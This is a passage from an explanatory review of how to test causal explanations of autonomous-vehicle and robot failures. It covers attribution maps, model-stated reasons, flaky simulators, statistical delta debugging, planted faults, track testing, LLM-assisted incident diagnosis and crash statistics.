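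This signal is real but modest. When the researchers flagged the tenth of new cases ranked riskiest, they caught about 40% of the tenth with the largest errors, four times as many as expected by chance. The method took about 3 to 21 minutes per case, which is too slow to warn a moving car.

In an intervention test, the maps identified regions that mattered to the plan better than RISE, a method that scores regions by hiding random parts of the image. Keeping the maps' highest-ranked regions preserved the plan better, and removing them disrupted it more. But concentrated maps are only correlated with bad plans, and a difficult scene could cause both. Testing whether relying on too little of the input causes bad plans would require making a planner rely on more of it and checking whether its errors fell.

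Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, leave a similar gap. Their planner reports how much "pressure" each of six driving rules, such as avoiding collisions or staying in lane, puts on its current plan. They checked that high pressure from a rule tended to be followed by the matching risk in the same simulated drive. But a car already close to another will have high collision pressure and high collision risk whether or not the collision rule shaped the plan.

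### Estimating an effect without rerunning the task

Researchers can sometimes test a predicted effect against measured ones. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much a robot's risk of failure would fall if a fault in its camera image, such as blur or fog, were removed. They compared the estimates with failure rates from 2,500 simulated runs per robot policy. When several faults occurred together, the average error was about 10 percentage points for OpenVLA and 6 for π0.5. General-purpose vision-language models given the same task were off by 24 to 31 points.

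A visible fault isn't necessarily the harmful one. OpenVLA failed in 43% of runs with fog, 85% with altered lighting and 96% with a shifted camera. If the lighting and camera faults occur together, fixing the lighting still leaves a 96% failure rate, so it can lower the rate by at most 4 percentage points. Fixing both could lower it far more. The comparison used average rates for each combination of faults, so it doesn't confirm the estimate for any single run.

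### Reasons that the model states

Some newer driving models write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before they plan. The reason is also an attribution, and Manalu and colleagues tested such reasons in four models. When they removed the object named in the reason from the images, the models stopped mentioning it. That is encouraging, but the new plan did not always match the new reason.

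Changing the meaning of the written reason while keeping the images the same had a limited effect on the plan. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most responsive model, it moved the plan at most 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. When that model's written reason included a move left or right, the plan went that way in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's plans went the stated way in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but they responded more to whether any text was present than to most changes in its meaning. Agreement between a reason and a plan is therefore not evidence that the reason produced the plan.

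### Which attributions have passed a test

| Attribution | Strongest test so far | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map alone | Changed game states contradicted popular readings of it | Hypothesis |
| Effect of removing an object from a photograph | Change of plan, with checks on the edit | Established for that plan, not for the drive |
| Ranking of single objects in a photograph | Repeats with new random seeds, which changed most ranks | Hypothesis |
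| Importance of an input during one phase | Whole task rerun in simulation | Supported for one robot policy, in successful runs |
| Blocked connection inside a network | Whole task rerun in simulation | Supported for the route, not for an object |
| Estimated benefit of fixing an image fault | Comparison with measured failure rates | Supported on average, not for a single run |
| Concentrated attribution or rule pressure as a cause of error | Correlation with errors or later risk | Warning sign; the cause is a hypothesis |
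| Reason stated by the model | Edited reasons and images, with mixed results | Hypothesis |

All the tests that measured success over a whole run used robot arms. The driving tests measured only changes in steering or in a single plan. An engineer who suspects from a heat map that a shadow or sign caused a car to crash therefore still has to rebuild the scene in a simulator, remove the shadow or sign, and run the drive again.

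## Checking an attribution with repeated runs and real-world evidence

Rerunning the drive without the shadow or the sign gives a clear answer only if the simulator produces the same result every time, and many driving simulators don't. Testers call a run flaky if its outcome can change when they repeat it with the same input. In a flaky scene, the crash may disappear by chance after the engineer removes an object.

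### Why one rerun can blame the wrong obstacle

Suppose a car crashes in 80% of runs of a scene with ten obstacles, and none of the obstacles has anything to do with it. An engineer removes each obstacle in turn and reruns the scene once. Each rerun has a 20% chance of passing anyway, so the engineer will blame two harmless obstacles on average. If the runs are independent, the probability of blaming at least one is

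1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The engineer could require three passes in a row before attributing the crash to an obstacle. That lowers the probability of a false attribution to 0.2³, or 0.8%, for each obstacle, and the probability of at least one among all ten to about 8%. But it also misses real causes. If removing an obstacle halves the crash rate to 40%, three passes in a row happen only 22% of the time.

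It is better to compare crash rates. With 30 runs of each version, a drop from 80% to 40% means about 24 crashes against 12, a gap that chance rarely produces. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. The engineer needs about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing ten harmless obstacles at that level also gives about a 40% chance of blaming at least one, so each test should use a stricter threshold.

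Searches for sufficient explanations have the opposite problem, because a chance crash can make a set look sufficient when it is too small. Suppose the true explanation has three obstacles and the search tries smaller sets first. If the scene has ten obstacles, ten sets of one or two include the obstacle that the car hit. If each of these sets produces the crash by chance in 5% of runs, a search that runs each set once has about a 40% chance of accepting one of them.

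### How often driving simulations are flaky

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured the problem in two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for the fifth, which was slow, and ran every test ten times. The table shows the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

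| Simulator and driving system | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
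| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so the high rates come from the more complex scenes, which had other vehicles, fixed objects and a junction. Engineers are most likely to need an explanation in scenes like these.

The variation remained after Amini and colleagues fixed the random seeds and traffic lights they could control. The neural networks always gave the same output for the same input, so they were not the source. The researchers suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software, and the noise that both simulators add to camera images, but they did not test these explanations.

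Running a test twice is a poor check for flakiness. In the three setups where the researchers checked, two runs revealed only 37% to 71% of the tests whose scores varied noticeably over ten runs, and four runs revealed 66% to 90%.

Engineers shouldn't simply discard flaky tests. The researchers watched videos of 40 of them and found only one with a physically impossible scene, in which the streets disappeared. Many of the others looked like ordinary driving. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in the next. A real car would also meet small variations like those between runs, so a scene in which the car crashes half the time may reveal a real weakness.

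The first step is therefore to measure the crash rate of the original scene. A falsifier that stops at the first crash may return a scene in which the car usually does not crash, and removing anything from it will appear to help.

Other work suggests that CARLA's problem is widespread. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes one possible defence, which is to run each test in two simulators and give priority to results on which they agree. Agreement makes a chance result less likely, but both simulators could share an error.

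### Delta debugging with repeated runs

Standard delta debugging, which shrinks a failing input by discarding parts that aren't needed, relies on one run to decide whether each smaller input still fails. Valle and colleagues replace that single run with a statistical comparison:

1. Run the original input 30 times and group the failures by their measured characteristics, such as where the robot left its track. The largest group becomes the target failure.
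2. Cut off everything after the failure, then try an input about half as long.
3. Run the shorter input 30 times and count how often the target failure occurs.
4. Accept the shorter input if it passes two tests. The odds of the target failure in the original must be at most 1.68 times the odds in the shorter input, and a rank test must find no significant difference in the failures' characteristics.
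5. If the input passes, shorten it again. Otherwise, put some of it back.

Suppose the original input fails in 24 of 30 runs, which gives odds of 4 (24 to 6). A shorter input that fails 22 times has odds of 2.75. The ratio of the two odds is 1.45, so the shorter input passes the first test. One that fails 21 times has odds of 2.33 and a ratio of 1.71, so the method rejects it. An input with a true failure rate of 80% would fail 21 times or fewer in about 13% of such trials, so the method will sometimes reject a good reduction even with 30 runs.

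The rank test has a different weakness, which Valle and colleagues acknowledge. It accepts the shorter input if it finds no difference, but it may find none because there are too few failures to compare.

Running each candidate thirty times is slow. A faster version tries each candidate once and continues if the result resembles the target failure. It runs the full comparison only when a single run doesn't match or when the search is about to finish. If the comparison fails, it goes back to an earlier input. A further version starts from moments when the system was in a stable state, such as when all the elevators had stopped with their doors open.

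The researchers tested the method on three systems with different sources of randomness. An elevator controller used a randomised algorithm to assign passengers. A small rover steered by a neural network had an unpredictable simulator and variable communication delays. A robot arm used GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model that generates movements from random noise. The next table gives average results for the elevators and the rover, using the version of the method that starts from stable states.

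| System | Reduction in time needed to reach the failure | Runs of the reduced input that reproduced the failure | Time to find the reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators, six full days of passengers | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Rover, three circuits | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |

For the robot arm, the main benefit of the faster version was speed on the three longest tasks. It did not consistently produce shorter inputs or more reliable failures than the slow version.

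Reduced inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing parts of the run that added random variation. That makes sense for the rover, which starts closer to the point of failure and has less time to drift onto a different path. But the acceptance rule probably contributes too, because it rejects inputs for failing much less often than the original but not for failing more often.

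Using fewer repeats saves time but can make the results less reliable. On one rover circuit, increasing the repeats from 10 to 30 raised the method's running time from 2 hours to 3.3, but the resulting inputs then reproduced the failure in 100% of runs instead of 56%. Forty repeats took longer and brought no consistent improvement.

The reduced input is not unique. When the researchers repeated the reduction ten times on each rover circuit, they got ten inputs of different lengths with every version of the method. An engineer can therefore use the reduced input as a convenient way to reproduce the failure, but should not assume that it shows exactly when the trouble began.

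The rover's inputs were stretches of a route, so this study doesn't show how well the method works on sets of obstacles. The number of runs is easy to estimate, though. The eight-obstacle example of delta debugging took 17 different tests, so repeating each one 30 times would take 510 runs. Confirming that {1, 3} is a necessary explanation would take 120 runs: 30 each for the original scene, the scene without obstacle 1, the scene without obstacle 3 and the scene without either.

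### Planting a known cause

Repeated runs reduce the risk that an attribution is due to chance, but they don't show whether the attribution method tends to find the right cause. Testing that requires failures whose cause is already known. Researchers can create such failures by introducing the cause themselves, then check whether the method finds it.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) added 20 faults to a simulated car's software, such as halving the distance at which it could see road markings. The car already had so many defects that they used only seven of the faults, chosen because they were easy to trigger and stood out from the other failures. They were comparing ways to generate tests, so they measured whether the tests exposed a fault, not whether an explanation identified it. In a study of attribution, choosing faults this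 way would make a method look better than it is, because it would leave out the subtle causes that engineers need help finding.

Their simulator could also repeat a run exactly, and it logged whether the faulty code had run. A researcher can therefore repeat a crash with the planted fault switched off to confirm that the fault caused it.

A planted test for obstacle explanations could work like this:

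1. Choose scenes in which the car reliably finishes.
2. Alter the controller so that it steers slightly left whenever a particular obstacle, say obstacle 4, is within lidar range.
3. Keep the scenes that now end in a crash, and check that the crash stops when the alteration is off.
4. Give the attribution method the altered controller as a black box and record where it ranks obstacle 4.

With ten obstacles, a random ranking would put obstacle 4 in the top three 30% of the time, so a method has to do much better than that. Attributing the crash to other obstacles isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may also depend on them. To measure how often a method wrongly attributes the crash to an obstacle, the researcher can add a decoy that the lidar can't detect and the car can't hit, since any attribution to the decoy is an error.

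The same approach can test interactions with one controller that swerves only when obstacles 2 and 4 are both in range and another that swerves when either is.

Some methods for locating faulty components have passed a version of this test. For example, Lyu and colleagues altered network weights, and Bartocci and colleagues made aircraft sensors fail. The planted cause in both studies was a defect inside the system, so these results don't show how well a method finds a cause in the environment.

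### Varying everything except the claimed cause

If three obstacles are enough to cause a crash, the crash should still happen when everything else changes. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They aim to turn one failure into a set of tests that engineers can rerun whenever the software changes.

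A language model reads the scene, the recorded run and the type of violation, then proposes a root cause, such as another vehicle partly blocking the car's route and the car neither slowing down nor going around it. The model then lists the conditions that must stay the same and suggests new versions of the scene with different vehicles, routes or weather. Ordinary code turns these into files the simulator can run. After each run, people review the evidence and decide whether the same failure mechanism occurred.

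That last step matters because the same symptom can have different causes, each of which can also produce other symptoms. In one example, the car originally collided with a vehicle on its route. When the language model received only the label "collision", its new scene led to a red-light violation. When it received the proposed root cause, the new scene reproduced both the collision and how it happened.

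Across six language models, stating the root cause raised the share of new scenes that clearly preserved the mechanism by 6.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The gain was 10.6 points (p = 0.011) when borderline cases were included, in which the critical interaction remained but the symptom was weaker. Both gains are modest and depend on the reviewers' judgement of what counts as the same mechanism.

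If a crash still happens when the other conditions are varied, that is evidence that the retained conditions are enough to cause it, at least across the variations tried. If it happens in all 20 randomly chosen variations, an engineer can be 95% confident that it would happen in at least 86% of others drawn in the same way. But this doesn't show that every retained condition is needed, so the engineer still has to check whether any can be dropped.

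Failed variations can be informative too. If the crash disappears whenever the weather is dry, the original explanation left out the rain.

### What the obstacle studies measured

The 2026 studies of obstacle explanations mainly evaluated how well their algorithms search, for example by counting simulation runs and measuring how far obstacles had to move. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but neither study measured whether the explanations help engineers. An engineer who learns that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause a crash may or may not repair the controller faster than one who watches a replay.

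An experiment could test whether explanations help engineers repair controllers. One group would get the correct explanation, a second only the replay, and a third the same number of obstacles chosen at random. The third group is important because any short list might help engineers concentrate. The researchers would then test the repaired controllers on new scenes, since a repair that works only on the original crash is of little use.

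The studies also used only the simulators LiteRacer and MetaDrive. Nobody has shown that the obstacles responsible for a simulated crash would also be responsible if a real vehicle crashed in the same layout.

### From the simulator to the test track

The closest evidence comes from repeating simulated failures on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studied a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and then continued. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a test site in California and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene with the Apollo software driving. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them.

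They then chose seven versions to run on the real site, using a Lincoln sedan and a moving pedestrian dummy. Of eight runs of the two versions that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe, including one collision. Of 15 runs of versions that had been safe in simulation, 14 were safe. The versions that failed in simulation were therefore much more likely to fail on the track than those that had been safe, though with only eight runs, their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

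The individual runs are a bigger problem for explaining a failure. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

| Test | Closest distance | Result | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, simulation | 2.23 m | Unsafe | – |
| Track run 1 | 2.06 m | Collision | Car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second |
| Track run 2 | 2.24 m | Unsafe | Car alternated between yielding and overtaking |
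| Track run 3 | 4.02 m | Safe | – |
| Track run 4 | 6.19 m | Safe | – |
| Second version, simulation | 1.91 m | Unsafe | – |
| Track run 1 | 2.44 m | Unsafe | Car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it |
| Track run 2 | 3.24 m | Safe | – |
| Track run 3 | 1.58 m | Unsafe | Car alternated between yielding and overtaking |
| Track run 4 | 2.24 m | Unsafe | Car alternated between yielding and overtaking |

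When Fremont and colleagues repeated one test, the runs failed for different reasons. A failure found in simulation can therefore recur on the road for a different reason. The suspected causes are only hypotheses, because Fremont and colleagues inferred them by replaying the car's logs and did not test them with further runs.

Part of the variation came from the track equipment. For example, a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulation also missed some details of the site. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly. Even five simulations with identical settings gave noticeably different paths, although those paths were closer to each other than to the real drive.

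To test whether a cause found in simulation also holds on the track, an engineer would have to repeat the intervention there as well as the failure. If the pedestrian's hesitation appears to be the cause in simulation, the engineer would run the track test several times with the hesitation and several times without it. Track testing is slow. Setting up the experiment took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so 30 repeats of a single version would take five to seven and a half hours.

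Setups that combine real and simulated elements can reduce the cost of real-world testing. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares two such setups with pure simulation and fully real driving, using a small vehicle with a camera and lidar. An engineer could test an attribution at each of these four stages. If removing an obstacle prevents the crash in simulation but not once the real sensors are in use, the simulated sensors are the obvious place to look for the source of the discrepancy.

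Some companies now train simulators on recorded data instead of programming them by hand. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), for example, describes a simulator that generates video from up to seven camera views in response to a vehicle's actions. Its developers evaluated the quality and consistency of the video, and how well driving systems that use the simulator plan on a standard benchmark. Good scores on these measures don't establish that a crash in the generated world would also happen on a real road.

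Because collisions are rare in recorded driving, Xiaomi added examples from CARLA, other graphics engines and video generators to the training data. A crash in the learned simulator may therefore reflect how another simulator represents crashes. Before using such a system to test the effect of removing an obstacle, researchers should compare its predictions with matched track runs with and without the obstacle.

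### Diagnosing a failure from a recording

After a failure in normal operation, engineers often have only a recording and may be unable to rebuild the scene accurately enough to rerun it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation developed at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless trucks in mines and quarries. An investigation there typically starts with a short written report, an approximate time and several gigabytes of data.

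The method first finds the moment when the truck stopped behaving normally and condenses the data into a timeline. Several language-model agents then look for causes separately, each with a different technique. For example, one builds a tree of events that could have led to the failure, and another traces messages through the code. The system ranks explanations higher when several agents reach them independently.

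Reports often include the writer's own theory, which can mislead an investigation, so only one agent sees it. That agent has to look for evidence for and against the theory. This precaution seems sensible, since an agent working alone followed a misleading theory in one case. In another, the agent that had seen the writer's theory was the only one to find a fully correct explanation, so discarding such theories would also have been a mistake.

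The researchers tested the method on 12 past incidents that engineers had since fixed. Its top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. The difference is too small to rule out chance, and the median cost rose from $0.94 to $8.69 per incident.

Judging the explanations proved harder than finding the file. For each of the 12 incidents, two experts compared the top three explanations with the known repair. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in only four, and they disagreed about five. In the other three, the method located the right code but neither expert accepted its explanation. If experts who know the repair disagree this often, a single engineer's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

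The timelines may be more dependable than the explanations. In eight cases, both experts considered the timelines good enough to narrow the search to the right area, including two cases where neither expert accepted any explanation. Agreement between the agents is weaker support than it appears, because they all work from the same timeline and could share its errors.

### A crash with several causes

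Official investigations combine recordings with physical evidence and interviews. One of the best-documented investigations examined a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched several times between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each switch discarded the record of earlier movement, so the system could not predict the pedestrian's path correctly. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but waited a second before acting,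 because Uber had added this delay to prevent unnecessary braking. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

An attentive driver, a system that kept its tracking history, or the car's original emergency braking might have prevented the death. Uber had switched off that braking while its own system was driving. Simulations by Volvo, which made the car, suggest that the braking would have avoided the collision in most of the variations tried.

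If each of these changes would have been enough alone, each missing safeguard is a necessary explanation by itself and has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the score can't rank them. The Safety Board, however, named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's limited oversight among the contributing factors. That distinction depends on what each party should have done as well as on what caused the crash.

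An engineer can learn a lot from the investigation without accepting its ranking of causes. The lost tracking history was a defect whether or not the driver was watching, and it might have gone unnoticed in another car with an attentive driver.

### What crash records can show

Regulators often have to act on groups of crashes that nobody can reproduce. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the software could detect and respond properly to poor visibility.

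Four such crashes are a good reason to investigate, but, like the dashcam collection, they include no uneventful drives, so investigators can't use them to estimate how much poor visibility raises the risk. They also can't tell from the reports alone whether a car would have stopped in clear air. They could examine that by reconstructing each scene and varying the visibility, or by testing the same cars on a track with and without artificial fog.

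Larger collections of crash data allow comparisons with human drivers. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their estimated odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

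It would be tempting to conclude that low light confuses the automated systems. That may be true, but a study that starts from crashes can produce the same pattern for another reason. Suppose automated vehicles do 20% of their driving at dawn or dusk and human drivers do 5%, and that both groups have the same crash rate per mile at all times of day. Then 20% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 5% of the human drivers' crashes will happen at dawn or dusk. The ratio of the odds is

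(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 4.75,

although dusk is no more dangerous for automated vehicles than for anyone else.

Matching crashes by features such as road type and weather doesn't remove this problem if the groups still drive at different times. Reporting rules can also distort the comparison. Companies that test automated vehicles may have to report minor bumps that human drivers wouldn't report to the police, and if those bumps happen mostly at junctions, turning will look more dangerous than it is. A better comparison would count crashes of similar severity on the same roads and divide the counts by the miles each group drove at each time of day. Crash reports don't include this mileage, so the companies that operate the vehicles would have to supply it.
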